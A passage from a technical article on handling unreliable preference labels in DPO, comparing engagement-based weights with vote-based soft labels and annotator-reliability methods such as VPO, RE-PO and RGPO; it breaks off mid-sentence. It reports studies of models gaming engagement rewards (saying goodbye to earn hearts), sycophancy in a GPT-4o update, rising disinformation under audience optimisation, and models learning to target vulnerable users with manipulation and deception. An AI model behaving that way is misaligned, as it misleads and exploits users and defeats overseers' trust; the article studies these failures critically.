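Neither e nor a correction based on it identifies which labels are flipped. cDPO and rDPO treat two pairs with the same margin the same way, even if ten experts agreed on one label and the other came from someone clicking at random. Dr. DPO gives pairs different weights, but these depend only on the model's current margins. A low weight may mean that the label is flipped, or that the pair is difficult and the model is wrong about it.

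The most serious case is a type of question on which annotators are wrong more often than right. If they choose a fluent falsehood over a clumsy truth 60% of the time, no value of e below one half can reverse that majority, so cDPO learns the falsehood weakly and rDPO learns it more strongly. Dr. DPO does even worse, because once the model has learned the majority's preference, it assigns low probability to the 40% of labels that are correct, and Dr. DPO then reduces their weight.

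## Why not weight pairs by engagement?

A single flip rate doesn't identify which labels are reliable, so a better method needs some information about each pair. Engagement measures are the easiest to collect. A company that runs a chatbot can record how people react to its answers, and forums such as Reddit display vote counts publicly. A developer could multiply each pair's DPO loss by the number of upvotes or hearts that the winning response received.

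Besides its low cost, engagement data has the advantage of coming from people who use the answers. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and they never have to use the answers they choose. A user who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out within a minute whether it works. A user who acts on a fluent but false answer may also notice that something is wrong, even if most annotators preferred that answer.

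### What Meta learned from heart reactions

The best evidence for using engagement comes from Meta's chatbot, whose users can attach a heart emoji, called a Love reaction, to any response. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict whether a response would receive a heart, given up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. Their training data contained 100,000 responses with a heart and 900,000 without. Only about 0.1% of responses receive a heart, so collecting 100,000 hearts takes roughly 100 million responses. On later conversations, the predictor's AUROC was 0.85, meaning it would score a response with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time.

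Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. They compared users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts on the first day. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of responses with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

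They then checked whether the predictor could forecast how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. For each of ten versions, they averaged the predicted score over 10,000 fixed prompts and compared that average with the change in hearts when real users tried the version. The correlation was 0.95. Ten is a small sample, but the lower end of a 95% confidence interval would still be about 0.80.

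Users usually react to single responses, while DPO needs pairs. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a dataset of ordinary preference pairs, randomly discarded one response from each pair and trained a reward model on the remaining "good" and "bad" responses. Its accuracy at ranking pairs was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs. The labels came from the original dataset, not from users' reactions, so the result shows that the format of the data is a small obstacle, but it doesn't show that hearts contain the right information.

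When Han and colleagues used the predictor as a reward, users gave more hearts. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same and setting the weight on predicted hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts was 9.7% higher at a weight of 0.1 than at 0, and 28% higher at 0.3 than at 0.

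These results are impressive, but they mostly concern how well one can predict and increase hearts. The only evidence that hearts matter for anything else is their weak link to retention, which is itself an engagement measure. The 28% gain raised the rate of hearts by 0.028 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.128%. If the relationship with retention were causal and held at this scale, this would improve the odds of a user staying by about 0.02%.

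Han and colleagues warn that the predictor, used alone, would give too much weight to "a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone". It was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, since users seldom give hearts to refusals. In the live test, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The score from a separate helpfulness model fell from 1.53 to 1.46 at the moderate weight and to 1.28 at the aggressive one, and the rate of safety violations rose from 11.4% to nearly 13% at both. Han and colleagues therefore recommend combining hearts with separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

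### Counts depend on exposure

An upvote count is the number of people who saw a response multiplied by the share of them who upvoted it. Only that share has much to do with quality. Suppose 10,000 people see an early answer and 2% upvote it, while 2,000 people see a later answer and 5% upvote it. The early answer gets 200 upvotes and the later one gets 100, even though readers of the later answer were two and a half times as likely to upvote it.

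Stanford researchers designed the Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) dataset around this problem. It contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Earlier comments tend to score higher because more people see them, so a higher score is weak evidence that readers prefer the earlier comment. The researchers therefore inferred a preference only when the later comment scored higher despite the earlier one's advantage, which excludes the pair in the example above.

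This makes the direction of the preference fairly credible, but not the size of the score gap, because SHP records when each comment appeared but not how many people saw it. Stanford reports that a model trained only on pairs where the winner had at least twice the loser's score became better at predicting preferences on a cooking forum. This supports using engagement, but the test labels came from the same kind of votes as the training labels. Large gaps seem to mark preferences that are easier to predict, which may not be preferences for the better answer. Stanford also cautions that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

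Votes also influence later votes. Reddit shows each comment's score, and the dataset's documentation cites research in which a high score made further upvotes more likely. If so, 400 upvotes represent far fewer than 400 independent opinions.

Comparing early and late comments can't fully separate exposure from quality, because people who answer first may know more. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) separated the two with an experiment. They showed 585 Reddit users ten-post screenshots of the site's popular feed, rotating the posts so that different people saw the same post in different positions. Participants had two minutes to pick one to three posts they wanted to read. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection by about 40%. For example, if 30% of people would pick a post at the top, about 20% would pick it lower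 down.

Position had no significant effect on how participants rated a post's quality, relevance or trustworthiness. Participants also seemed unaware of its influence, since only 27 of the 585 named it as a reason for their choices. If a developer used such clicks as weights, two equally good posts could get weights in a ratio of about 3 to 2 because of where they appeared. The log(a/b) shift would then turn an evenly split vote into a 60% preference.

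The same experiment found no evidence that existing votes attract more votes. Some participants saw the number of upvotes and comments on each post and others did not, but this made no significant difference to which posts they picked. The result doesn't contradict the research on voting, because every post came from a trending feed, where high counts are normal, and participants were choosing what to read rather than upvoting.

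Exposure bias is at least fixable in principle. A company that knows how often it displayed each response can divide reactions by views or randomise the order of responses, but someone who scrapes a forum usually can't do either.

### Audiences reward more than accuracy

Correcting engagement for exposure leaves an approval rate, and people approve of responses for many reasons. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what else changes when a model learns to win over an audience. In their social media task, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote competing posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 readers with different biographies, each of whom commented on two posts and picked one.

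El and Zou used rejection fine-tuning and text feedback rather than DPO. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the post that most readers picked, along with the reasoning that preceded it, and discards the losing post. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the readers' comments.

After training with text feedback, Qwen wrote posts that beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, which El and Zou describe as a 7.5% engagement gain. GPT-4o checked the posts against the original articles and found disinformation in 4.79% of the trained model's posts, up from 1.66% before training, a relative increase of 188.6%. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. These errors appeared even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful.

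The 188.6% figure is the largest of eight results for this task. El and Zou also ran the experiment with an audience defined by demographic details, such as age and income, instead of biographies.

| Model and training method | Biographies: gain in win rate (points) | Biographies: change in disinformation | Demographics: gain in win rate (points) | Demographics: change in disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
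| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +5.4 | +139% | +2.4 | −12% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +7.5 | +189% | +5.7 | +77% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +2.8 | −15% | +5.1 | −25% |
| Llama, text feedback | +2.4 | −29% | +5.8 | −3% |

Engagement rose in all eight cases but disinformation rose in only three, so this experiment doesn't show that engagement generally favours falsehoods. Other side effects were more consistent. When the same models wrote election campaign statements, populist rhetoric increased in all eight cases, by 6 to 25%. When they wrote sales pitches, misrepresentation of the product also increased in all eight, though some increases were small compared with the variation between repeated measurements.

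Another reason for caution is that the audience was simulated. El and Zou point out that real readers may know enough about a story to penalise an invented detail. They tested only one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that humans found the pitches more persuasive, but El and Zou did not test whether human readers would have rewarded the false news posts.

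The experiment does show that a model can become more popular whether its accuracy rises or falls. That alone is a serious problem for anyone who wants to weight accuracy labels by popularity.

### Approval can reward flattery

When users react to answers to their own questions, they may prefer the ones that agree with them. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

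A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI considered this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data, so the episode is only suggestive evidence against approval signals.

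OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company sided with the users and launched it. If a fault makes people give more positive feedback, measuring positive feedback won't reveal it. Meta's suggestion that developers use predicted hearts to decide which models to release has the same weakness, which is presumably why Han and colleagues insist on other checks as well.

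People's preference for agreement predates this episode and isn't limited to feedback from thumbs buttons. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness portion of Anthropic's HH dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a statistical model to predict which response people had chosen. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to favour truthful responses.

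This complicates the case for reliability weights, because the bias that makes approval a poor guide is also present in ordinary comparison labels. Discarding the thumbs data and keeping the labels doesn't remove it. Training on such labels may not make a model more sycophantic overall, though. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

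*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) studied a more extreme version of the problem. Models were trained with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, they learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

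Small groups can also dominate an engagement count simply by reacting more often. If 2% of users each gave 50 times as many hearts as the average user in the other 98%, they would supply about half of all hearts. Weighting by hearts would then give them about as much influence as everyone else combined, whether or not they were good judges.

### Signals that models and people can game

Han and colleagues found that their model had learned to increase its heart reward by saying goodbye. The share of its responses containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% without the heart reward to 2.0% at the moderate weight and 2.8% at the aggressive one. Both trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly.

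People tend to give a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages in the training data containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The end of the conversation seems to have prompted both the heart and the farewell, but the model learned that farewells lead to hearts. More data of the same kind would not fix this, because the correlation is real. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high.

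People can also game engagement measures. Someone who wants a chatbot to recommend a certain product could open a few hundred forum accounts and upvote every answer that mentions it. If pairs are weighted by upvotes, this works even when nobody has tampered with the labels, because the upvotes change which labels count most. The attacker would have to corrupt the labels or the estimates of their reliability if pairs were weighted by reliability instead.

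### How much of this applies to DPO?

None of the training experiments above used DPO, so they support the case against engagement weights only by analogy. The two studies of Reddit are about the counts themselves, so their findings apply however a developer uses them.

| Source | Signal | Training method | Bearing on engagement weights in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Hearts from real users | Reward model, then fine-tuning on the best of four responses | Analogy |
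| El and Zou | Choices by simulated readers | Rejection fine-tuning and text feedback | Analogy |
| OpenAI | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Reinforcement learning | Analogy |
| Williams and Carroll | Feedback from simulated users | Reinforcement learning | Analogy |
| Sharma and colleagues | Human comparison labels | Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning | Direct for bias in the labels, analogy for training |
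| Stanford | Reddit votes | Preference models | Direct for bias in the counts |
| Chan and colleagues | Posts that people chose to read | None | Direct for bias in the counts |

The analogy is imperfect, mostly in ways that favour engagement weights. In reinforcement learning, a model produces new responses during training and learns which ones earn a reward. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the model cannot try out new ways of manipulating users. This protection weakens if a company keeps collecting pairs from its latest model and retraining, because manipulative responses that work can then spread from one round to the next.

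Using engagement as a weight would probably do less harm than using it as a reward or a label. In the experiments on hearts, thumbs and simulated readers, engagement decided which responses the model should imitate. If annotators have marked the accurate response in a pair as better, an engagement weight keeps that label and only changes how hard DPO pushes the model towards it. The effect of the weights also tends to fade over a long training run if the model can fit every label.

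Weighting by engagement should do the most harm where annotators disagree. Suppose a chatbot answer that ends with a goodbye is preferred in half of the pairs that compare it with one that doesn't. If winning responses with a goodbye get twice as many hearts as those without one, weighting by hearts gives their pairs twice the influence. A model that learns one general habit from all these pairs would favour goodbyes two to one, even though the annotators were evenly split.

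### The weight can change the question

The central objection to engagement weights, which doesn't depend on any of these experiments, is that they can change the target of training by changing how much each reaction counts. A developer sets a reliability weight by asking whether a label is right, and uses it to try to get closer to the original target.

If the developer knew exactly which labels were flipped, she could reverse them and train on the preferences she had set out to collect. But even if her engagement data were perfect, free of exposure bias and fake accounts, a dull but accurate answer would get less weight than an entertaining one. Better engagement data would bring the trained model closer to what people react to, which may not be what she wanted.

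A defender of engagement could reply that the two may go together in practice. Users who find that an answer works will sometimes upvote it, so a high count may be a sign that the label is right. This is a reasonable hypothesis and a developer can test it. Let e be the flip rate, and let g be the average engagement on flipped labels divided by the average on correct ones. After weighting, the share of the total weight that falls on flipped labels is

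e′ = e·g / (e·g + 1 − e)

If g is 1, engagement is unrelated to correctness, and weighting by it leaves the flipped labels' share of the weight at e. When e is 20%, a g of one half lowers the effective flip rate to 11%, so the engagement weight acts as a reliability weight. But if flipped labels attract three times as much engagement as correct ones, the effective rate rises to 43%, and above a ratio of 4, flipped labels carry most of the weight.

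A developer can test this by having experts check a few hundred labels, then calculating g, the ratio of average engagement on the flipped labels to that on the correct ones. Whether g is above or below 1 will probably vary by subject, and an average across subjects would hide the difference. For spreadsheet formulas, g may well be below 1, because users can see whether a formula works. For health advice or political news, it could easily be above 1, because readers often can't tell that an exciting claim is false.

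Even where g is below 1, raw engagement is an odd scale for a weight, because reliability can't exceed 1 and upvotes have no upper limit. An answer with 10,000 upvotes may be about a more popular subject than one with 100, and it isn't a hundred times as likely to be correct.

### When engagement is the goal

The objection fails if engagement is the developer's legitimate goal rather than a proxy for something else. Someone who trains a model to write jokes for a comedy app may judge quality only by whether people laugh. An editor may want a model that writes headlines readers will click on, as long as a separate check keeps the headlines accurate.

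But in these cases engagement should decide the label, and the weight should still reflect reliability. Suppose the app shows two jokes to 1,000 people each, and 30 react to joke A while 20 react to joke B. The label "A is funnier" is probably right, but chance could explain the difference. If we treat every reaction as independent, the probability that A really has the higher reaction rate is about 92%. If 10,000 people see each joke and the counts are 300 and 200, the probability is above 99.9%.

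The larger audience justifies a slightly higher weight because it leaves less doubt about which joke is funnier. Weighting by the winner's reactions would give the second comparison ten times the influence of the first. A developer might accept that if she wants popular material to dominate, but the weighting would then reflect her priorities rather than correct for noise.

A developer can also legitimately use popularity to decide which prompts matter most. If users ask about cooking ten times as often as about chess, she may want the model to be better at cooking. She can then give every cooking pair a higher weight, whichever response won. This changes how the model resolves conflicts between the two subjects, but it doesn't favour either response within a pair.

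The hardest cases are those where user satisfaction seems like a legitimate goal but immediate reactions measure it poorly. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training on momentary approval works well when people can judge success on the spot, as with working code or a clear explanation. It works much less well for relationships, difficult decisions and long-term goals, where the answer a person wants to hear may not help them. They propose that companies offer an optional mode trained on later outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress towards their goals.

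A longer-term engagement measure such as retention may not provide this. OpenAI's first response to the GPT-4o episode included a plan to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily, but Han and colleagues note that very long-term signals like retention are much harder to model than hearts, because they depend on much more than any particular response. Anderson and colleagues add that continued use isn't always a good sign, since some people would be better off using the assistant less. A person who asks whether to leave her job might give a heart to an answer that tells her to resign tomorrow, return every day for a month to talk about it, and still wish she had received the other answer.

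## How can votes and repeated labels show which pairs to trust?

Comparing the votes for both responses in a pair gives evidence about whether the label is reliable, while the winner's upvotes alone measure engagement. A response that beats another by 101 votes to 9 is probably the one most readers prefer, but a win by 15 to 14 could easily have gone the other way.

### Turning votes into a soft label

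Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, brought this idea to DPO. Their method, Vote-based Preference Optimization (VPO), replaces the definite winner with a soft label calculated from the votes. Let θ be the share of people who prefer response A to response B. Before counting any votes, VPO assumes that θ follows a Beta(c, c) distribution, which is symmetric around one half and completely flat when c = 1. It then treats the v₁ votes for A and v₂ votes for B as independent choices, each of which goes to A with probability θ. Bayes' rule turns the starting distribution into Beta(v₁ + c, v₂ + c), and the soft label is the mean of that:

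q = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

In effect, each response starts with c imaginary votes. VDPO, the DPO version of the method, puts q into the soft-label loss. The margin for a pair then settles at logit(q), which equals log((v₁ + c)/(v₂ + c)). The table shows three pairs with c = 1. Its last column gives the probability, under the same assumptions, that more than half of people prefer A. VPO doesn't use this probability.

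| Votes | Soft label | Margin | Probability that a majority prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 to 9 | 0.91 | 2.32 | above 0.999 |
| 15 to 14 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 14 to 9 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.85 |

The imaginary votes hardly change the estimate for 14 out of 23 votes, lowering it from 0.61 to 0.60, although Cho and colleagues describe 0.60 as a moderate estimate that allows for how few votes there are. Imaginary votes matter only for very small counts, such as a 2 to 0 win, where they lower the estimate from 1 to 0.75.

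The soft label measures how divided people are. The reliability of the label "most people prefer A" also depends on how many people voted. Votes of 15 to 14 and 1,500 to 1,400 give almost the same soft label, but the probability that a majority prefers A is 57% in the first case and 97% in the second. VPO suits a developer who wants the model to reproduce the split, but the last column is the better target if she wants it to learn the majority's choice.

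### What VPO gained on Reddit data

Cho and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA 7B for one epoch on SHP, the dataset of Reddit comments. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's answers with the same model's answers before preference training. The prompts were 360 Reddit posts and 805 more general instructions from AlpacaFarm. The table gives percentage win rates with the reported error ranges. The cDPO column uses a soft label of 0.7 for every pair.

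| Model and prompts | DPO | cDPO, e = 0.3 | VDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Reddit | 52.9 ± 2.0 | 50.6 ± 2.1 | 53.4 ± 2.1 |
| Pythia, AlpacaFarm | 55.9 ± 1.5 | 49.6 ± 1.5 | 57.1 ± 1.5 |
| LLaMA, Reddit | 42.1 ± 2.2 | 48.4 ± 2.2 | 51.8 ± 2.2 |
| LLaMA, AlpacaFarm | 32.7 ± 1.5 | 52.1 ± 1.6 | 55.4 ± 1.6 |

On Pythia, VDPO leads DPO by about one point or less, well within the error ranges. On LLaMA it leads by 10 points on Reddit prompts and 23 on AlpacaFarm, which is far too much to be chance. But ordinary DPO had made LLaMA worse, and its answers on AlpacaFarm beat the starting model's only a third of the time. cDPO, which uses soft labels but ignores the votes, led DPO by 19 points on AlpacaFarm. So VDPO's advantage seems to come mainly from using soft labels of any kind, since these stop the margins from growing without limit. The vote counts may account for the remaining 3 points or so.

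Even those 3 points are uncertain. The error ranges seem to account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs, which could be large. When Cho and colleagues lowered c from 1 to 0.3 on Pythia, the AlpacaFarm win rate fell from 57.1% to 49.1%. That change barely alters the soft labels (for 14 votes to 9, from 0.600 to 0.606), so they seem unlikely to have caused an eight-point drop. Cho and colleagues used the same comparison to choose c = 1, which scored best of five values on AlpacaFarm, so its AlpacaFarm result for Pythia in the table is probably a little too high.

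VPO also works with IPO, a variant of DPO that trains towards a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. The vote-based version multiplies the target margin by 2q − 1, so an evenly split pair has a target of zero. This raised Pythia's win rate on Reddit prompts by 3.9 points, while the other three win rates changed by less than one point.

Cho and colleagues also tested VDPO on UltraFeedback, which has scores from 1 to 10 assigned by GPT-4 instead of votes. They treated 2 to the power of each score as a number of votes, so a response that leads by two points gets a soft label of about 0.8. On prompts from the dataset, Pythia's win rate rose from 50.1% with DPO to 57.4% with VDPO. On AlpacaFarm it rose from 53.9% to 56.9%, but when corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, it was lower with VDPO (56.6%) than with DPO (58.1%). These results suggest that a measure of how strongly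 a judge prefers one response can be useful without votes, but they aren't evidence about votes themselves.

The Reddit models also showed how votes can reflect entertainment as well as quality. Cho and colleagues found that the IPO model's answers were often more engaging but less clear, and suspected that this came from Reddit, where engaging but unhelpful comments can collect many upvotes. In one SHP thread, a user asks why shower water feels different on the head than on the body. A clear explanation has 6,018 votes. A comment that mentions nerves and tells the reader to search for "human homunculus" has 21, and one that explains how hair absorbs and holds heat has 9. When the last two are paired, VPO gives the homunculus comment a soft label of 0.69, so it still pulls the model towards the vaguer comment, but less far than DPO would. If the vaguer comment had won by 2,000 votes to 9,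 its soft label would have been above 0.99.

### Reddit votes are not ballots

VPO's formula would be right if each voter had read both responses and picked one without knowing what others had picked. But Reddit users vote on each comment separately, so the same person can upvote both, and some people see only one of them, which gives early comments an advantage. The displayed score in SHP is upvotes minus downvotes plus one, and Cho and colleagues used it directly as the number of votes. The same score can reflect very different levels of approval. For example, a score of 101 could mean 100 upvotes and no downvotes, or 600 upvotes and 500 downvotes.

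A larger c can allow for readers copying one another's votes. Setting c = 10 gives exactly the same soft label as setting c = 1 and counting every ten votes as one, so the 101 to 9 pair gets 0.85 instead of 0.91. But no value of c can correct a bias in the ratio of votes. If one comment leads only because five times as many people saw it, a larger c moves the label closer to one half but leaves it on the wrong side of one half.

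Even so, Reddit votes carry some signal. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to a placebo test. They were studying whether training on preferences makes models write less like people, and they used supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate given answers) rather than DPO. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on human answers from SHP and the Q&A site StackExchange, giving more weight to answers that people had preferred. Each weight was proportional to e^s, where s is the answer's preference score, standardised among the answers to the same question. With five evenly spaced scores, the top answer would get 52% of the weight and the bottom one 3%.

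For each of the four combinations of model and dataset, Yuan and colleagues also trained ten controls with the same weights shuffled at random among the answers to each question. All 40 controls assigned lower probability to unseen human answers than a model trained with equal weights did, so uneven weighting makes predictions worse when the weights are assigned at random. But in all four settings, the real weights improved the model's fit to held-out preferences more than any of the ten shuffles did. If the votes carried no information, the probability of the real weights beating every shuffle in all four settings would be only about 1 in 15,000.

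As in Stanford's test, the held-out preferences came from the same kind of votes, so the result doesn't show whether votes predict accuracy. It also gives little evidence of how large the benefit would be in DPO, because Yuan and colleagues ran DPO only in separate experiments without the vote-based weights. A developer could run the same kind of control on VPO by shuffling the soft labels among the pairs while keeping every winner the same. The closest comparison Cho and colleagues made was with cDPO.

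### Estimating how far to trust each annotator

A vote total treats every voter alike. If the developer also knows who cast each vote, she can give more influence to people with a better record. Suppose three annotators, who are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, judge the same pair. The best one votes for A and the other two vote for B. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the annotators err independently, the probability of seeing these votes is

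- 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108 if A is better
- 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042 if B is better

The posterior probability of A is 0.108/(0.108 + 0.042) = 0.72. A majority vote would have labelled B the winner.

The same calculation is simpler in log-odds, because each vote then adds or subtracts logit(r), where r is the annotator's reliability. The three annotators' votes have weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. A vote from someone who guesses at random has zero weight, and a vote from someone who is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite answer. Since 2.20 is more than the other two weights combined, the weighted result always matches the best annotator's vote and is right 90% of the time. A simple majority vote would make the labels worse, because it is right only 83% of the time. The two weaker annotators' votes still help in judging confidence, since the posterior rises to 0.97 when all three agree.

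Developers rarely know these reliabilities in advance. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them for errors in patient records without knowing the true answers. This sounds circular, but agreement between annotators contains the necessary information. If annotators i and j are right with probabilities rᵢ and rⱼ and err independently, their rate of agreement a satisfies

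2a − 1 = (2rᵢ − 1)(2rⱼ − 1)

For the three annotators above, the pairwise agreement rates a would be 66%, 58% and 54%, so 2a − 1 would be 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the two values that involve the best annotator and dividing by the third gives 0.32 × 0.16/0.08 = 0.64. This is the square of 2r − 1 for that annotator, so r = 0.9. Two annotators would not be enough, because many combinations of reliabilities produce the same agreement rate.

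When hundreds of annotators each label a few pairs, Dawid and Skene's method uses the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority votes, and scores each annotator against them. It then uses those scores to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The method can estimate a table of error rates for each annotator instead of a single reliability score, so it can represent someone who calls too many pairs a tie.

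Annotators who are right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as the three in the example, so the method has to assume that most people do better than chance. It also can't detect mistakes that annotators share, and it will score an annotator as unreliable if she holds a minority view.

*Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) adapted this approach to comparisons. Its model, Crowd-BT, estimates each annotator's quality together with a Bradley-Terry score for every item. The scores allow votes on some pairs to serve as evidence about others. If many good annotators rank A above B and B above C, a lone vote for C over A looks doubtful even if nobody else compared those two.

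### RE-PO combines the annotator's record with the model's margin

In DPO, the scores come from the language model's margins, so *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the annotators' reliabilities while the model trains. The method, Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization, starts every annotator at a reliability of 0.9 and repeats three steps on each batch of pairs.

The first step calculates the probability w that each recorded label is correct. If the annotator's current reliability is η and the margin is m, then

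w = η σ(m) / [η σ(m) + (1 − η) σ(−m)]

Since logit(w) = m + logit(η), the model's margin m adds to the log-odds just as one more vote would. The table shows the result for two annotators.

| Margin m | w if η = 0.9 | w if η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| −2 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| +2 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Next, RE-PO updates the policy with w as a soft label, so the push on the margin is w − σ(m), the same as in Luo and colleagues' method. When η is above one half, w is always larger than σ(m), so the push shrinks for a suspicious label but never changes sign. Cao and colleagues write that a low w reverses the direction of training towards the true preference, which is not quite right for DPO. The model can still learn the opposite preference, but only from other pairs.

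Finally, RE-PO moves each annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels in the batch, by default a tenth of the way. If an annotator's reliability is 0.9 and their labels in the batch have an average w of 0.7, their new reliability is 0.88.

Dawid and Skene pool the votes on a pair, but RE-PO treats each label as a separate choice from a possibly divided population, which the annotator then records correctly or incorrectly. If the model were fitted on its own to the votes of the three annotators above, with their reliabilities held fixed, it would give A a probability of about 0.63. This estimates how often people would choose A, while the earlier figure of 0.72 is the probability that A is the one true answer.

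Many datasets don't record who labelled each pair. For these, RE-PO assigns every label to one virtual annotator, whose reliability η is the average over the real annotators. If half the labels come from someone who is right 95% of the time and half from someone who is right 65% of the time, every label starts from η = 0.8. This shared value can't distinguish careful labels from careless ones, so only the margin separates one pair from another, and RE-PO then has the same weakness as Dr. DPO.

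### How well does RE-PO work?

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model already matches people's real preferences exactly. This is a strong assumption, because such a model would not need training. They acknowledge that if the model starts out badly wrong, RE-PO may assign high confidence to incorrect labels. The estimates can also fail late in training if the model has memorised every label. Its margins are then large and positive everywhere, so every w approaches 1 and all annotators begin to appear perfectly reliable.

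In practice, RE-PO can estimate annotators' reliability well. Cao and colleagues took GPT-4o's labels as the truth, flipped a growing share of the labels in copies of UltraFeedback and trained a half-billion-parameter model. With a single annotator, the estimates closely followed the real reliability. With two, the estimate fell for the annotator whose labels they were corrupting and stayed steady for the other. The added errors were random, which is the easiest case.

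Cao and colleagues also give examples of real labels that RE-PO rated as unlikely to be correct. One prompt asks for the topic of a text and allows only a number as the answer. The response marked as better begins with the correct number and then invents a long series of other problems and solutions, some of them wrong. The rejected response gives the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated the probability that this label was correct at 0.037, and most readers would probably agree that the label is wrong. Cao and colleagues don't report how often labels with such a low w turn out to be wrong, so the examples show only that the method can find real errors.

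Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to 805 prompts against a reference model's answers. The table gives length-corrected win rates in per cent.

| Training data | Model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts, one virtual annotator | Mistral 7B | 28.5 | 35.5 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, one virtual annotator | Llama 3 8B | 40.8 | 44.1 |
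| MultiPref, 227 identified annotators | Mistral 7B | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| MultiPref, 227 identified annotators | Llama 3 8B | 36.7 | 41.1 |

RE-PO improved on DPO every time. On the UltraFeedback prompts, it also beat rDPO, which scored 28.1% on Mistral, and a version of DPO with one soft label for all pairs, which scored 29.7%. When Cao and colleagues repeated the MultiPref evaluation with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, the gains were almost unchanged, at 2.7 and 4.1 points. But when they added RE-PO to CPO, another relative of DPO, uniform soft labels did slightly better on Mistral.

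The gain of 7 points on Mistral depends on the settings. With other starting reliabilities, between 0.55 and 0.99, the win rate was about 31%. With faster or slower updates to the annotators' estimated reliabilities, it ranged from 30.1% to 33.4%. All of these win rates beat DPO's 28.5%, but a developer who couldn't tune the method on the benchmark would probably gain 2 to 5 points.

It is also unclear how much the annotators' identities contributed. The average gain was 5.2 points on datasets without identities and 3.7 on those with them, although knowing the identities should help. The datasets differ in too many other ways for this to show that identities are useless. The cleanest test would be to train on MultiPref twice, once with the real annotators and once with a single virtual annotator.

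### RGPO settles the labels before training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the annotator model separate from the language model. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), first runs Dawid and Skene's procedure on the votes to estimate the probability that A is better, B is better, or they are tied. RGPO labels each pair with the most probable answer and drops the ties. This happens before DPO begins, so the language model's mistakes can't affect the labels.

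RGPO then gives each remaining pair a weight. It sets aside the votes for a tie and shares out a total of 1 among the other voters in proportion to their reliability scores. If a share P of that total is on A's side, the consistency of the pair is

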